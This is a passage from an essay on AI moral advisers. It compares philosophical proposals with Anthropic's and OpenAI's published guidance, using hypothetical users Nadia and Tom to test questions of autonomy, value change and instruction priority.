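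An assistant can reduce this influence by asking both questions, saying where its figures come from and suggesting that Nadia sleep on the answer. It can't remove the influence, but friends and leaflets influence people too. A more practical objection is that information may not help someone who has already decided. Nadia asked for help with caring less, and a list of considerations might feel like a polite refusal. The assistant could address this by helping her after she has chosen.

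### Advisers that reason and advisers that ask

Philosophers proposed AI moral advisers before modern chatbots existed. In 2018 Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu described an "artificial moral adviser" that would take the user's moral principles, gather the relevant facts and work out what the principles imply. They modelled it on the "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every relevant fact and has no biases. Their adviser would be more modest, needing only the facts that bear on the decision and applying the user's principles instead of its own.

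This could be very useful for Tom. Suppose he believes that siblings should share the care of their parents fairly. The adviser could point out that his sister spends fifteen hours a week on it and he spends one. That would show him that his guilt has a basis in his own principles, and he could deal with it by doing more.

An adviser that always reasons from the principles a user starts with can't advise the user on replacing them. If Nadia tells it that people should make the most of their talents, it will advise her to stay ambitious, but that principle may be the one she wants to give up.

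Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a "Socratic" assistant in 2020, partly because they thought an adviser like Giubilini and Savulescu's left the user too passive. Their assistant would question users about their reasons, point out unclear ideas and faulty logic, and supply facts, while users drew their own conclusions. It could ask Nadia why talents create duties and whether she would say the same to a friend. She might drop the principle, or find that she still believes it and is only tired. Lara and Deckers were more worried by proposals to leave moral decisions entirely to machines, which they thought might hold back moral progress.

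Jon Rueda, Richard Volkman and other writers have since asked whether one artificial questioner is enough. In 2023, Volkman and Katleen Gabriels argued for several AI conversation partners, each trained in a different tradition of moral wisdom. A Stoic partner and a Confucian one would probably ask Tom very different questions about his parents. Having several partners makes it harder for one system's outlook to become the user's. However, someone still has to choose the traditions, and Tom might keep talking only to the partner that excused him.

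In more recent work, Gordon and colleagues defend Socratic AI, arguing that users still earn their improvement. Rahman and colleagues used chatbots that acted as thinking partners, roughly the kind Lara and Deckers had in mind, and their results are evidence against assuming that a questioner is neutral. Nobody seems to have tested the two kinds of adviser against each other with people who want to change a value.

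### What Anthropic tells Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the character and behaviour the company wants from Claude. It says Claude should attend to users' immediate wants, their deeper goals and the unstated standards they expect an answer to meet. Claude should also respect users' right to make decisions about "things within their own life and purview" and give weight to their long-term flourishing, without being paternalistic or dishonest.

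Decisions about Nadia's career are clearly hers to make, so Claude may voice a concern but should then help her in the way she wants. Anthropic also tells Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". On a sensible reading, Nadia wants work to hurt less and take up less of her life, but would not want to become careless with her clients.

In its guidance, Anthropic describes moralising as disrespectful, so Claude shouldn't lecture Tom. But Anthropic also describes flattery and enabling unhealthy patterns as corrosive, and honesty and encouraging genuine connection as signs of real care. Claude could therefore ask Tom what he feels guilty about before trying to relieve the guilt, and could suggest that he talk to his sister. If he came back every night for reassurance, Claude could give it while showing that it cares about him having other sources of support.

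Anthropic's test for whether someone relies on Claude too much is whether the person, on reflection, "would endorse" relying on it. This works for a user who wants working code and doesn't want to learn programming. But when the help changes a person's values, Anthropic's guidance on helpfulness doesn't specify whether their judgment before or after the change counts. Anthropic also wants people to leave conversations with Claude feeling better off, but a person helped to stop feeling guilty would do so even if the guilt was deserved.

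Tom's family is also a difficult case. Anthropic asks Claude to use good judgement about the wellbeing of people it isn't acting for, but its examples are people in the conversation, such as the other side in a negotiation. Tom's parents and sister are absent, and Claude has only his account of them. Anthropic acknowledges in the preface that Claude may not always behave as the document describes.

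### What OpenAI tells GPT

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to judge well in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the spec is now organised around five core values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Another of the five is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

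The passage most relevant to Nadia is one that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. In it, OpenAI says it wants its model to consider how users might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more deliberately. The model can raise such considerations and help users reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they might decide as "a decision the user has already made". So OpenAI rejects the version of the reflective approach in which an assistant acts on behalf of the wiser Nadia.

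So the model could ask Nadia about money, purpose and whether this has been an unusually bad month, and help her if she still wanted to go ahead. For Tom, OpenAI's guidance on his family is firmer than Anthropic's passage, because OpenAI's value of care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. OpenAI also tells the model not to take a user's side merely because it thinks the user wants it to, so it should not tell Tom that his parents are unreasonable just to comfort him.

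OpenAI's own examples are easier than either request. One user might regret sending an angry email, and another might see that a harder choice better serves their deeper commitments. Reflection helps both users act on values they already have, whereas Nadia wants to change the deeper commitment itself. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases, and Nadia's request supports his complaint.

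The rules on conflicting instructions give an answer, perhaps unintentionally. In the previous version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models that a later message from a user replaces an earlier one that it contradicts. Mowshowitz finds the order of authority fundamentally unchanged in the new version. If this rule still holds, Nadia's instruction to delete her limit overrides the instruction that set it. The rule is sensible for minor changes of mind, such as which font to use. But in Nadia's case it settles the question Dai thinks needs philosophy, and it favors her later self, whereas the wife in Parfit's story would have kept her promise to the young nobleman.

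People sometimes use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through products built by other businesses, which can give the models instructions. Under OpenAI's rules, those instructions outrank the user's. Anthropic also generally trusts these businesses more than users, but it reserves some protections for users that a business can't remove. OpenAI notes that users may be unaware of these instructions and that their goals may differ from the developer's. If Nadia's firm supplied the assistant, it could have told it to encourage commitment to the job, so she would do better to ask one that her employer doesn't control.
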